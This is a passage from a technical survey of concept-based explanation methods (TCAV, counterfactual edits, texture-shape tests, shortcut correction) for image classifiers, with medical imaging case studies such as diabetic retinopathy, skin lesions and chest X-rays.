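A table of similarities between concept vectors is a quick first check. Nicolson and colleagues fit each concept several times and average the similarities only over pairs with different random negatives, because shared negatives could make vectors more alike. Similarities between repeated fits of the same concept serve as a baseline. In their ImageNet network, "field" was most similar to "grass" and "earth", as expected. The table can also reveal opposing concepts. In the simple Elements data, the "red" vector pointed partly away from "blue" and "green", so a high score for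 red might mean that blue lowers the logit.

Even when two concept vectors have a low similarity, their overlap can change the result. Suppose the "triangle" vector is (1, 0), the "red" vector is (0.3, 0.95), and the gradient is (2, −0.5). The similarity is 0.3, and the sensitivity to "red" is positive, at 0.6 − 0.475 = 0.125. Removing the triangle component from the "red" vector and rescaling it gives (0, 1), which changes the sensitivity to −0.5. An analyst can recompute the score this way in seconds, and a change of sign means that the original result depended on the overlap.

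It is better to prevent the overlap by choosing example images in which the suspected concepts vary independently. In the formula above, the unwanted term disappears when p⁺ = p⁻. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the examples for a suspected shortcut from a single class. For "ruler", these could be melanomas with and without a ruler, so that signs of melanoma largely cancel out. If rulers often appear next to skin markings, the analyst has to balance the markings too. The images used for ICON should be balanced in the same way, as the shares of 4.5% and 45% for the same artefact show.

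If balancing isn't possible, one can test the rival concepts together. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), Teneggi and Sulam test whether a concept still helps predict the classifier's output once the other concepts are known. "Stick" may be linked to predictions of "dog" only because dogs in photographs often have one. Their method keeps the amounts of "tail" and "paws" in a photograph and draws a new amount of "stick" that would be typical for them. If "stick" adds nothing, the real and redrawn values should be indistinguishable. A simulated gambler bets on telling them apart, and the concept counts as important if the gambler's money grows twentyfold, a threshold that limits false positives to 5%. The result depends on how well the method can model the relationships among the concepts, and on whether the real cause is among them.

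Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, instead force the vectors apart. They fit all the vectors at once and minimize

L + α × (sum of squared cosine similarities between different vectors),

where L measures how well the vectors fit their concepts and α sets the strength of the penalty. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, this made the vectors nearly perpendicular with little loss of accuracy on average. But some vectors got better at detecting their concept, such as "pale skin", and others got worse, such as "young". When α was too large, accuracy collapsed, because the penalty then favours perpendicular vectors that needn't represent anything.

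To test whether the separation is useful, Erogullari and colleagues trained a network to recognize blond hair after adding timestamps to 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others. They also added white boxes to about half of the pictures with timestamps and a tenth of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from the activations improved accuracy slightly on pictures with timestamps but reduced it considerably on clean ones. When they removed the separated vector instead, the network did well on both. This is good evidence that separated vectors are better for removing a shortcut, but the experiment didn't measure TCAV scores.

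For TCAV, forcing concept vectors to be perpendicular could hide a real effect. Beards and moustaches are both facial hair, so a network may well respond to them in overlapping ways, and perpendicular vectors would then misrepresent at least one of them. Teneggi and Sulam also point out that perpendicular vectors don't make concepts statistically independent. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the amounts measured along them are correlated if the two activations tend to rise together.

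None of these checks can separate the effect of red from that of triangles using only images from E3, where the two always occur together. The analyst has to create images the dataset lacks, such as a blue triangle or a red square.

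## Confirming a hypothesis by changing the images or the training data

A picture of a zebra without stripes takes work to make, but it helps check a TCAV score, which can be misleading for two reasons. The vector for "striped" may contain something besides stripes, and a tiny calculated step along it may affect the logit differently from removing the stripes. An experiment that changes the pictures themselves needs no concept vector, so it doesn't depend on a well-chosen set of striped images. The main weakness of such experiments is that it is hard to change only one thing. But if a high TCAV score and an altered picture both suggest that the classifier relies on stripes, they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

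### Captions that are sometimes wrong

To create a case with a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote a caption at the bottom of each training photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber. They trained four networks, each with a different noise level. The noise level was the chance that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption, so at 0% every caption matched its picture. A network could learn to recognize the objects, read the captions, or do both.

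To find out whether each network relied on the images or the captions, the researchers tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. They then computed TCAV scores for the image and caption concepts. They derived the image vectors from photographs of each class, and the caption vectors from captioned pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

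The scores tracked the accuracies for both cabs and cucumbers. At every noise level, the networks recognized cabs mainly from the image, and the image concept scored high. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption. As the noise level rose, accuracy on cucumber images without captions improved, and so did the score for the image concept.

This is good evidence that TCAV can pick out the right cue, though it comes from only four networks. Accuracy without captions is only an approximate ground truth, because it measures whether the network can classify the photograph alone. A network that passes this test might still change its answer to "cucumber" if that word were written under a photograph of a cab.

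De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) used misleading labels of this kind in *Visual-TCAV*. They trained five networks on the same three classes, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images. Each tag was a letter in a coloured square of random size and position, with "Z" for zebras, "T" for taxis and "C" for cucumbers. They then tested each network on 200 wrongly tagged pictures per class, with a "Z" on the taxis, a "T" on the cucumbers and a "C" on the zebras.

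The more tags a network's training data contained, the less accurate the network was. Accuracy fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks classified as taxis. The TCAV scores didn't reflect this decline. In the networks trained with tags, they were high for both objects and tags, even though the two contributed very differently to the predictions. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV counting only the sign of each effect. They propose a measure that takes the size of the effect into account, and it followed the accuracies more closely.

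The two experiments are compatible. TCAV can show that a cue raises the logit, but if two cues both raise it, TCAV may not show which one determines the prediction when they conflict.

The networks made little use of the "Z" tag on zebra images, and the one trained entirely on tagged images classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. An analyst could test whether stripes, manes and grass drive this network's zebra predictions without finding that rule. Seeing that the "C" and "T" tags lower the zebra logit would be a clue to it.

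### Heatmaps and the people who read them

Kim and colleagues also used their caption networks to test whether people can learn the same thing from heatmaps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker judged one network, with either 0% or 100% noise, in six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two heatmap methods. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their heatmaps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption on 10-point scales, and rated their own confidence.

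Workers using the heatmaps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or favoured the wrong concept. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. For cabs at 0% noise, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied mainly on the image.

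Kim and colleagues contrast these results with TCAV's success, but the workers judged heatmaps and never saw the TCAV scores, which the researchers interpreted themselves. A fairer test would have shown the scores to a second group of workers and asked the same questions. They would probably have done well, since the answer is almost obvious from two numbers labelled "image" and "caption". However, someone must think of testing the caption before those scores can be computed.

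### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody already suspects. Kim is also a co-author. They planted the shortcuts so that the right answer was known, as with the microscope artefact that Rane and colleagues used to test ICON. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they gave the images in one class a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

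To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They then counted how many images switched to the class that had the signal in training. They classified a network as flawed if more than 85% switched. For comparison, they treated networks as sound if fewer than 10% switched for any combination of signal and class.

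On hand X-rays, TCAV detected the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts by name, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of flawed and sound networks. A small difference might still exist, but the scores would have given an analyst no reason to suspect a flaw. TCAV raised few false alarms about sound networks, while heatmaps often highlighted a signal that the network ignored.

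Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
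|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the flawed network. The caption study lacked this comparison, in which TCAV did better than heatmaps, but by only one point. The medians are rough, since people who had the warning but no explanation preferred the flawed network to the sound one.

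A later study of the same question, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), reaches a more positive conclusion. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. The study introduces a measure that can compare all types of explanation, based on how explanations differ between networks with and without a shortcut. An analyst with only one network has no shortcut-free copy to compare it with, and so could still miss a difference that the measure detects.

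Another approach is to edit many parts of the images and see which edits change the prediction. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) tested this on a classifier trained to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks added to 10% of the horse training images. A program replaced one segment of an image at a time with generated content, and a table recorded how often replacing each kind of segment changed the prediction.

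Removing the watermark changed the prediction for about 1% of all images, or about a fifth of the 5% that had a watermark. Someone inspecting explanations one by one would need to look at many before noticing the pattern. The table omits segments that change 1% of predictions or fewer, so it could also have left out a slightly rarer watermark.

### Adding or removing one concept

The causal concept effect is the average change in a classifier's output when an analyst adds a concept they have already named and changes nothing else. Suppose a classifier gives three zebra photographs zebra probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and gives the same photographs without stripes 0.40, 0.80 and 0.30. The differences are 0.55, 0.10 and 0.55, so the effect of stripes is their average, 0.40.

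Unlike a TCAV score, the effect depends on the size of the change as well as its direction. Measuring it also requires no access to the network's activations, so an auditor could test a commercial classifier that returns only its predictions.

Goyal and colleagues compared the two measures on several kinds of images. In images of coloured bars, they could change the colour exactly. They also pasted the same object at the same place in some photographs of bathrooms and showers, two classes they chose because they are easily confused. With classes that were easier to tell apart, the networks' predictions tended not to depend on the object. For faces, the task was to tell women from men and the concept was blond hair. They couldn't change the hair colour of the people photographed, so they estimated its effect with StarGAN, a program that changes hair colour in photographs.

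| Task and concept | Share with the concept in each class | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical bar, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Horizontal or vertical bar, red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Bathroom or shower, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Bathroom or shower, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Woman or man, blond hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
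| Woman or man, blond hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 1.00 |

With even a mild imbalance in the training data, a concept with little or no causal effect had a TCAV score above 0.7. A neutral concept should score about 0.5 on TCAV and 0 on the causal effect, so the gap between the two measures is a little smaller than it looks. For each task, the TCAV score was higher when the causal effect was larger. TCAV may therefore be useful for ranking networks by how much they rely on a concept, even where it can't show whether they rely on it enough to matter.

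The definition assumes that someone can change one concept while leaving the others as they are. Goyal and colleagues point out that this can fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. Removing a zebra's stripes means giving it another coat. Painting it brown also removes the black-and-white contrast, and painting it white leaves an animal that the network has probably never seen. A large drop in the zebra logit with only one of these coats would be weak evidence that stripes drive the prediction. The evidence would be stronger if the logit fell by a similar amount with several coats, and much less when the artist changed only the width of the stripes.

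When images can't be edited by hand, a generative network can make pairs that differ in one concept. Goyal and colleagues trained such a generator on the same data as the classifier. For images of bars, averages over newly generated pairs were close to the true effects. In one case the estimate was 0.59 and the true effect was 0.58. Estimates from edited versions of real test images could be much too low, at 0.30 in the same case and 0.04 in another where the true effect was 0.39. The generator may also have learned the correlation under study, so it may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle.

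One suggested check treats the class itself as the concept, which should produce a large effect. Another assigns a made-up concept to each picture by coin flip, which should produce no effect. On coloured digits, the first check gave an effect of 0.152, where the maximum possible was about 0.2, and the second gave 0.003. Failing either check would be a reason to discard the results, but passing both doesn't prove that the edits change only the intended concept.

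### From horse to zebra

Newer image editors can make far more realistic changes. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, applied one to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, including the classes zebra and sorrel, a reddish-brown horse. They didn't tell the program to add stripes. It searched for a small change to a picture x that would give it the other class's label, by looking for a new picture x′ that minimizes

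L(F(x′), y′) + λd(x′, x).

L is small when the classifier gives the label y′, d measures how far the new picture is from the original, and λ sets the balance between L and d. F adds some noise to the picture, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. A final step restores the original pixels outside the region that changed most.

The filter F is necessary because a network's label can change for no visible reason. Kim and colleagues made imperceptible changes to other images, and their network classified 99% of the altered images as zebras. An editor that accidentally introduced such fine patterns could make any concept seem decisive. The filter removes these patterns, so people should be able to see any change that remains.

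For zebras and sorrels, the program reached the intended label 47% of the time when the measure of distance favoured small, local changes, and 81% of the time when it allowed broader ones. Jeanneret and colleagues note that the network uses a picture's context, which may be why local edits often failed. These rates don't show which changes were responsible. If the successful edits to horses mainly added stripes, they would be strong evidence for the stripes hypothesis, because the program could have changed something else, such as the grass.

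Adding stripes to a horse in an image tests whether stripes are enough to make the network predict "zebra" when the animal has a horse's body, but not whether the network needs stripes to make that prediction. A network could classify any striped horse as a zebra and still recognize a plain-coated zebra by its upright mane. To test both, an analyst should add stripes to horses and remove them from zebras, and report the change in the zebra logit as well as how often the label changes.

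Edited images can also suggest hypotheses for later testing. Edited pictures of faces suggested that one classifier used frowning as a sign of age. Jeanneret and colleagues then photographed a person with and without a frown against the same background, and the prediction changed from young to old when the person frowned. Using new photographs avoids any artefacts from the image editing. One person is a very small sample, but fifty such pairs would not be hard to collect.

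When people check edited images for a concept test, they should judge whether anything other than the stripes changed. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), people judged whether an edited sorrel horse convincingly looked like a zebra and how close edited pictures were to the originals. Those questions are useful for assessing the quality of an edit, but an edit that also straightened the mane and dried the grass might still be rated very realistic.

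A more realistic image editor isn't always better for testing a concept. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a generator that lets users switch concepts on or off while preserving the correlations between features. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) also carries the effects of each change over to other concepts. This is useful for seeing how a scene would look in the rain. But if "striped" goes with "savanna" in the training data, an editor that preserves the correlation may change both, and the experiment then can't show which of them affected the prediction.

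### Texture and shape

Other experiments change the texture or shape of whole pictures to see what networks rely on in general. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 labelled the paper's best-known picture, a cat with the skin of an elephant, as "Indian elephant".

People and networks classified 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the texture 78% of the time and GoogLeNet 69%.

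The preference for texture over shape isn't built into the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the ResNet-50 trained on the original images. A finding about stripes in one ResNet-50 may therefore not hold in one trained differently.

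The experiment makes the stripes hypothesis more plausible but doesn't test it, because zebras weren't among the 16 categories. It also measures which cue determines the prediction when shape and texture conflict. A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may still need the outline to recognize an ordinary cat.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the pictures didn't test shape against texture fairly. The borrowed textures also included colour and pieces of outline, and they filled the background as well as the object. Participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

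Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the tiles. A 3 × 3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. The table shows the results.

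| Weakened cue | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 80% | 98% |
| Overall shape | 83% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 76% |
| Colour | 92% | 100% |

By this test, the network depends mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62% of its accuracy when the researchers disrupted local shape, so this dependence also varies with training.

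Burgert and colleagues repeated the test for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found that predictions for 88% of them relied more on local shape than on texture. But they name zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall as outliers with unusually low reliance on local shape. Cutting a zebra image into 36 tiles and shuffling them destroys the animal's outline, but many tiles still show stripes.

This result fits the stripes hypothesis well, and the method uses no concept vectors. But like ACE's collages of zebra patches, it doesn't separate stripes from the rest of the coat, and the tiles also contain grass. The smoothing filter can't show whether stripes drive the prediction either, because it may blur narrow stripes but leave wide ones visible. A zebra could then keep its score after its texture has supposedly been removed. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their changes only reduce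 a cue and can add artefacts, such as the straight edges between shuffled tiles. A useful next step would be to shuffle tiles that contain only the animal's coat, and then tiles that contain only the background.

### Correcting the network

The remaining interventions change the network. If the network relies on a shortcut, removing the shortcut's influence should reduce errors on pictures where the shortcut is missing or misleading. Removing the influence of a legitimate feature, such as a zebra's stripes, should instead increase errors.

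In *Seeing Why* (2026), maps of the evidence used by a small quantum image classifier showed that it recognized leopards mainly by the edge of the picture. Testing only spots, stripes and rosettes would have missed this. The leopard photographs had a dark top row, and a border two pixels wide typically accounted for 89% of the evidence, although it covered only 23% of the area. Replacing the border with each picture's average value cut accuracy on leopards to 10%.

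The researchers then trimmed 4% from each side of the pictures and retrained the classifier. The border's share of the evidence fell to 17%, and the rest moved to the leopard's body and legs. But the retraining also used random crops, so the trimming may not fully explain the change. The researchers had also based the trim on the border they found in the test pictures, which makes those pictures less useful as an independent check.

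Retraining produces a new network, so it shows what the old training data encouraged and doesn't directly reveal what the old network did. Removing a concept's direction from the activations leaves the rest of the original network in place, much like editing a feature of a sparse autoencoder. One way to do this is to replace the activations a with

a′ = a − (v · a − m)v,

where v is the concept vector, scaled to length one, and m is the average of v · a over images without the shortcut. Every image then has the same amount of the concept as an average clean one.

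In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender compared this kind of removal with other corrections. One method continues training with a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the concept. Another, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, adds edited pictures to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the class. They also included two methods that don't use explanations. One rebalances the data, and the other gives more weight to the groups with the most errors. They deliberately made the tests hard by using little data and very strong shortcuts.

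The methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two, and adding edited pictures was the most consistently effective. Bender helped develop that method, so a comparison by another group would be useful. The result suggests that changing the data corrects a classifier more reliably than deleting a direction, which makes sense if the direction is imprecise. In the experiment on blond hair by Erogullari and colleagues, removing the ordinary timestamp vector made predictions on clean pictures worse because the vector also contained something useful.

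A failed correction is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the network may use the shortcut in a way that one direction doesn't capture. A successful correction is stronger evidence, provided that removing random directions doesn't help as much. After training with a penalty on sensitivity to the concept vector, a TCAV score near 0.5 proves little unless the errors also fall, because the training was designed to make the network insensitive to that vector.

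Average accuracy can hide such a change. Suppose that 95% of the pictures contain the usual combination of class and shortcut, and that the network classifies 99% of these correctly but only 20% of the others. Its average accuracy is 95.1%. If a correction lowers accuracy on the usual pictures to 96% and raises it on the others to 90%, the average rises only to 95.7%, although the error rate on the others has fallen from 80% to 10%.

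An analyst therefore has to measure each group separately, which requires knowing which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender found this a serious obstacle, because labelling by hand is often impractical and an automatic method that clusters heatmaps struggled with complicated features and very small groups. Choosing settings for the corrections was also hard when the validation data contained few exceptions to the shortcut. If only five pictures show a zebra away from grass, one more correct answer raises the accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points.

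## Hypotheses about medical image classifiers, checked with experts

Doctors use agreed criteria to grade eye disease and diagnose skin cancer, so an analyst can treat each sign in the criteria as a concept and check whether a network responds to it as a doctor would. If the network responds to a sign that the criteria link to a different diagnosis, it may be making an error, or it may have picked up something about the disease that doctors have missed. The concept vector may also be wrong, which is a serious risk in medicine because the signs of a disease tend to appear together.

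### Grading diabetic retinopathy

In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. The disease is treatable but can cause blindness. Doctors grade it on a five-point scale, using photographs of the back of the eye.

| Grade | Name | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No visible damage |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) |
| 2 | Moderate | Microaneurysms with some bleeding or other damage |
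| 3 | Severe | Widespread bleeding, beaded veins or abnormal small vessels |
| 4 | Proliferative | Fragile new vessels or bleeding inside the eye |

Kim and colleagues used the signs doctors look for as concepts for a network that predicts the grade, and discussed the results with a medical expert, Zahra Rastegar. For grade 4, the diagnostic signs scored high and a sign that isn't diagnostic scored low. This is encouraging, but one of the diagnostic signs they name is scarring from laser treatment, which shows a doctor has already treated the eye. A network that relied on scars could do well on treated patients and still miss new vessels in untreated ones.

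For grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a concept called HMA, which appears more often in grade 2. Kim and colleagues describe HMA as "aneurysms", though the abbreviation usually covers haemorrhages as well. They considered its high score consistent with the network's frequent mistake of rating grade 1 eyes as grade 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less importance for grade 1. Kim and colleagues suggest that TCAV could help experts fix such errors, but they don't report changing the network, so whether HMA caused the errors remains untested.

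The score also leaves the explanation incomplete, because it shows only that HMA raises the grade 1 logit, which by itself makes a rating of grade 1 more likely. HMA would explain the error only if it raised the grade 2 logit more than the grade 1 logit. Suppose that moving along the HMA vector raises the grade 1 logit at a rate of 1 and the grade 2 logit at a rate of 3. The difference then shifts towards grade 2 at a rate of 2. Removing HMA's effect on only the grade 1 logit would increase that rate to 3 and make the error worse. The doctor may have meant that HMA should count for less whenever the eye has only mild disease, which is a different correction. Measuring how the difference between the two logits responds to HMA on grade 1 photographs would show whether HMA favours the wrong grade.

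Overlap between the concepts could also matter, because eyes with haemorrhages usually have microaneurysms too. The HMA vector might therefore partly represent microaneurysms, which are a sign of grade 1. Kim and colleagues used relative vectors for these concepts, which should reduce the problem if the negative examples include enough microaneurysms. A more direct test would be to paint out any haemorrhages in grade 1 photographs that the network rated grade 2, and see whether it then rated them grade 1.

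### A dermatologist's list of signs

Dermatologists look for irregular structures in a lesion to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a neural network does the same. The network, an Inception v4 model trained on 9,640 images, was part of a successful entry in a 2017 skin-lesion competition. It scores each lesion as a mole, a melanoma or a seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth).

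The example images came from two collections of lesion images with expert labels, one of 200 images and the other of 823. For each concept, Lucieri and colleagues fitted 20 vectors at one layer, using images of lesions without the concept as negatives. They compared these vectors' scores with those of 50 random vectors, which they fitted to images with randomly assigned labels.

With the larger collection, the scores closely matched the textbooks. Regular streaks, regular dots and a typical pigment network, which is an even grid of coloured lines, raised the mole logit, while irregular versions of these features and a blue-white veil over the lesion lowered it. For melanoma, the effects were reversed. The smaller collection gave similar results, but many of its readouts were barely better than chance, probably because some concepts had only 25 to 40 positive examples. Lucieri and colleagues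 left out concepts whose readouts were less than 55% accurate.

They conclude that the network uses the same kinds of concepts as dermatologists, but correlated labels could produce the same pattern. Irregular structures are more common in melanomas than in moles, so each "irregular" vector probably also contains other differences between the two diagnoses. Nicolson and colleagues also found that irregular features scored high in their melanoma classifier, but they judged the vectors unreliable.

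The results for seborrheic keratosis make this explanation more plausible. Most signs of melanoma also raised the logit for this harmless growth, which is not what one would expect from the melanoma criteria. Lucieri and colleagues cite a study that found dots, blue-grey areas and network-like structures in these growths, so the network may have learned a real association. But their concept images contained only melanomas and moles, so the vectors may partly mean "not a mole", which would raise the logits for both melanoma and seborrheic keratosis. Fitting each vector only on melanomas, with and without the sign, would help distinguish these explanations.

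Lucieri and colleagues checked the scores against the dermatology literature, and one of them, Stephan Alexander Braun, worked in hospital dermatology departments. They also sorted 300 test images along the vectors and judged that the top and bottom images fitted the concepts. They didn't alter any lesions or retrain the network.

### Concepts that come in degrees

Some medical signs are hard to divide into present and absent. For instance, pathologists give breast tumours a higher grade if the cell nuclei are larger, but every nucleus has a size. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) therefore replaces the two example sets with a measurement for each image, such as nucleus size. The method fits a vector whose dot product with an image's activations predicts the measurement as closely as possible. This vector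 points towards larger nuclei, and the sensitivity along it is computed as in TCAV.

Graziani and colleagues tested a ResNet-101 that had learned from more than 40,000 small pieces of lymph-node images to detect breast cancer, with an accuracy of 92%. For the concepts, they took 300 pieces of breast tissue from another collection, in which people had outlined every nucleus. They measured the average area of the nuclei, two aspects of their shape, and three of their texture. They also proposed a new score:

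Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of sensitivity),

where R² is the share of the measurement's variance that the vector explains. They then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so the top concept always gets 1 or −1.

Texture influenced the classifier's predictions most. "Contrast", which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. "Correlation", which measures how well a pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so higher correlation pushed predictions strongly towards healthy tissue. Nuclear area also had a statistically significant effect. The two shape measures had Br scores near zero, and Graziani and colleagues suspect that the vectors for these measures were little better than random directions.

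Unlike the ordinary score, Br is higher when the fit is better. It mostly measures how consistent the sensitivities are, although Graziani and colleagues introduced it to account for the size of the sensitivities. If every sensitivity were a thousand times smaller, the mean and standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and Br would not change.

Graziani and colleagues compared the results with the Nottingham criteria for grading breast cancer and noted that the importance of contrast fits with dark-staining nuclei, one sign of abnormality. The match is loose because a nucleus can be uniformly dark and have little contrast, and because the criteria grade how abnormal a tumour is, while the network only detects whether one is present. They report no review by a pathologist and no change to the network. The method is still useful wherever someone can measure a concept. Lucieri and colleagues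 considered it for skin lesions but decided that most of their concepts were too hard to quantify.

### Ink marks and large multimodal models

Doctors' criteria don't include shortcuts, so testing a list of diagnostic signs won't reveal them. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for shortcuts by testing up to 20,000 common English words as concepts, along with specialist terms. A large multimodal model takes text and images and gives a probability to each possible next word. It has no melanoma logit because it has no fixed list of classes, so the researchers had it complete a sentence such as "this lesion is" and measured the log-probability of "malignant".

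Janizek and colleagues use CLIP to rate how well each word matches each image in an unlabelled set, so they don't have to collect pictures for each word. They fit a vector that predicts these ratings from the model's activations, much as Graziani and colleagues do with measurements. A concept's importance is the model's average sensitivity to it over all the images, which takes the size of the sensitivity into account. The result applies only to one model with one prompt, because adding solved examples to the prompt can change the sensitivities without changing the model's weights.

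The researchers first trained models on artificial pictures in which they controlled the link between each feature and the label. The concept scores tracked the features' measured effects for six of eight pairs, such as red/green and square/circle, but not for top/bottom or left/right. The researchers then reversed the correlation between one feature and the label in the audit images. The method still got the direction of that feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated CLIP's ratings with the model's answers.

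For skin cancer, they examined two small versions of OpenFlamingo, an open model from 2023, because the method needs gradients, which companies don't provide for commercial models. In one version, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", a kind of bleeding under the skin, ranked among the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant". The images that best matched these concepts showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with ink before a biopsy, so the ink suggests that a doctor was already suspicious.

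One or both of these concepts were significant for darker skin whether or not the prompt included solved examples, but for lighter skin only when it included none. Janizek and colleagues tested this pattern by generating pictures of bare skin and adding four purple dots. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" in exactly the cases the researchers had predicted. Correctly predicting every combination is much stronger evidence than a high score, because if purple always raised that probability, the dots would have affected lighter skin under both prompts.

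Janizek and colleagues also found that concepts related to faces and scalps lowered the probability of "malignant" in the other version. Generated pictures with a face or scalp did get lower probabilities than pictures of plain skin. They conclude that the model is less likely to label an identical lesion malignant when it is on a face, but the generated skin contained no lesions. They also measured only the word "malignant", so the result would look the same if a face lowered the probabilities of both "malignant" and "benign". Pasting the same real melanoma onto an arm and a scalp and comparing the probabilities of both words would be a better test.

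In a separate test on chest X-rays, the word "wiring" ranked high, and the best-matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. These are probably another sign of earlier medical care, but Janizek and colleagues don't report removing the wires to check. The team, which included a dermatologist, interpreted the images itself and didn't retrain either model to ignore ink or body parts.

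### Eyeliner, X-ray exposure and pale eyelids

An expert panel can be more useful if it sees the visual features that change a classifier's prediction before anyone has named them. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to eight prediction tasks with retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays.

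The researchers trained an image generator to reproduce each picture while preserving the classifier's output. The generator has thousands of internal settings, many of which control one visible property. A program raised and lowered each setting, recorded how much the classifier's probability changed, and selected the settings with the most consistent large effects. The panel then saw the same pictures with more or less of each property. The panel included engineers, social scientists, an ophthalmologist and a radiologist, and at least five of its members co-authored the paper.

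| Classifier's prediction | Change that makes the prediction more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Less visible vessels on the white of the eye | Known association |
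| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Confounder: sex and age |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Confounder: how sick patients have X-rays taken |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid edge | Possibly new |
| Male | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Possibly new, or specific to the dataset |

Finding known signs suggests that the method works, and the eyeliner result shows why the panel needed people who weren't doctors. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. Changing the eyeliner changed the prediction, so the classifier probably responds to it, but eyeliner doesn't cause anaemia. The paper is inconsistent about the X-rays, reporting in one place that over-exposed images raised the probability of an abnormality and in others that under-exposed ones did.

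A subtler confounder involved the corneal arcus, a ring around the cornea that becomes common with age. A thicker ring lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred the sickest patients elsewhere. The panel knew this, though the images don't show it, and suspected that the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

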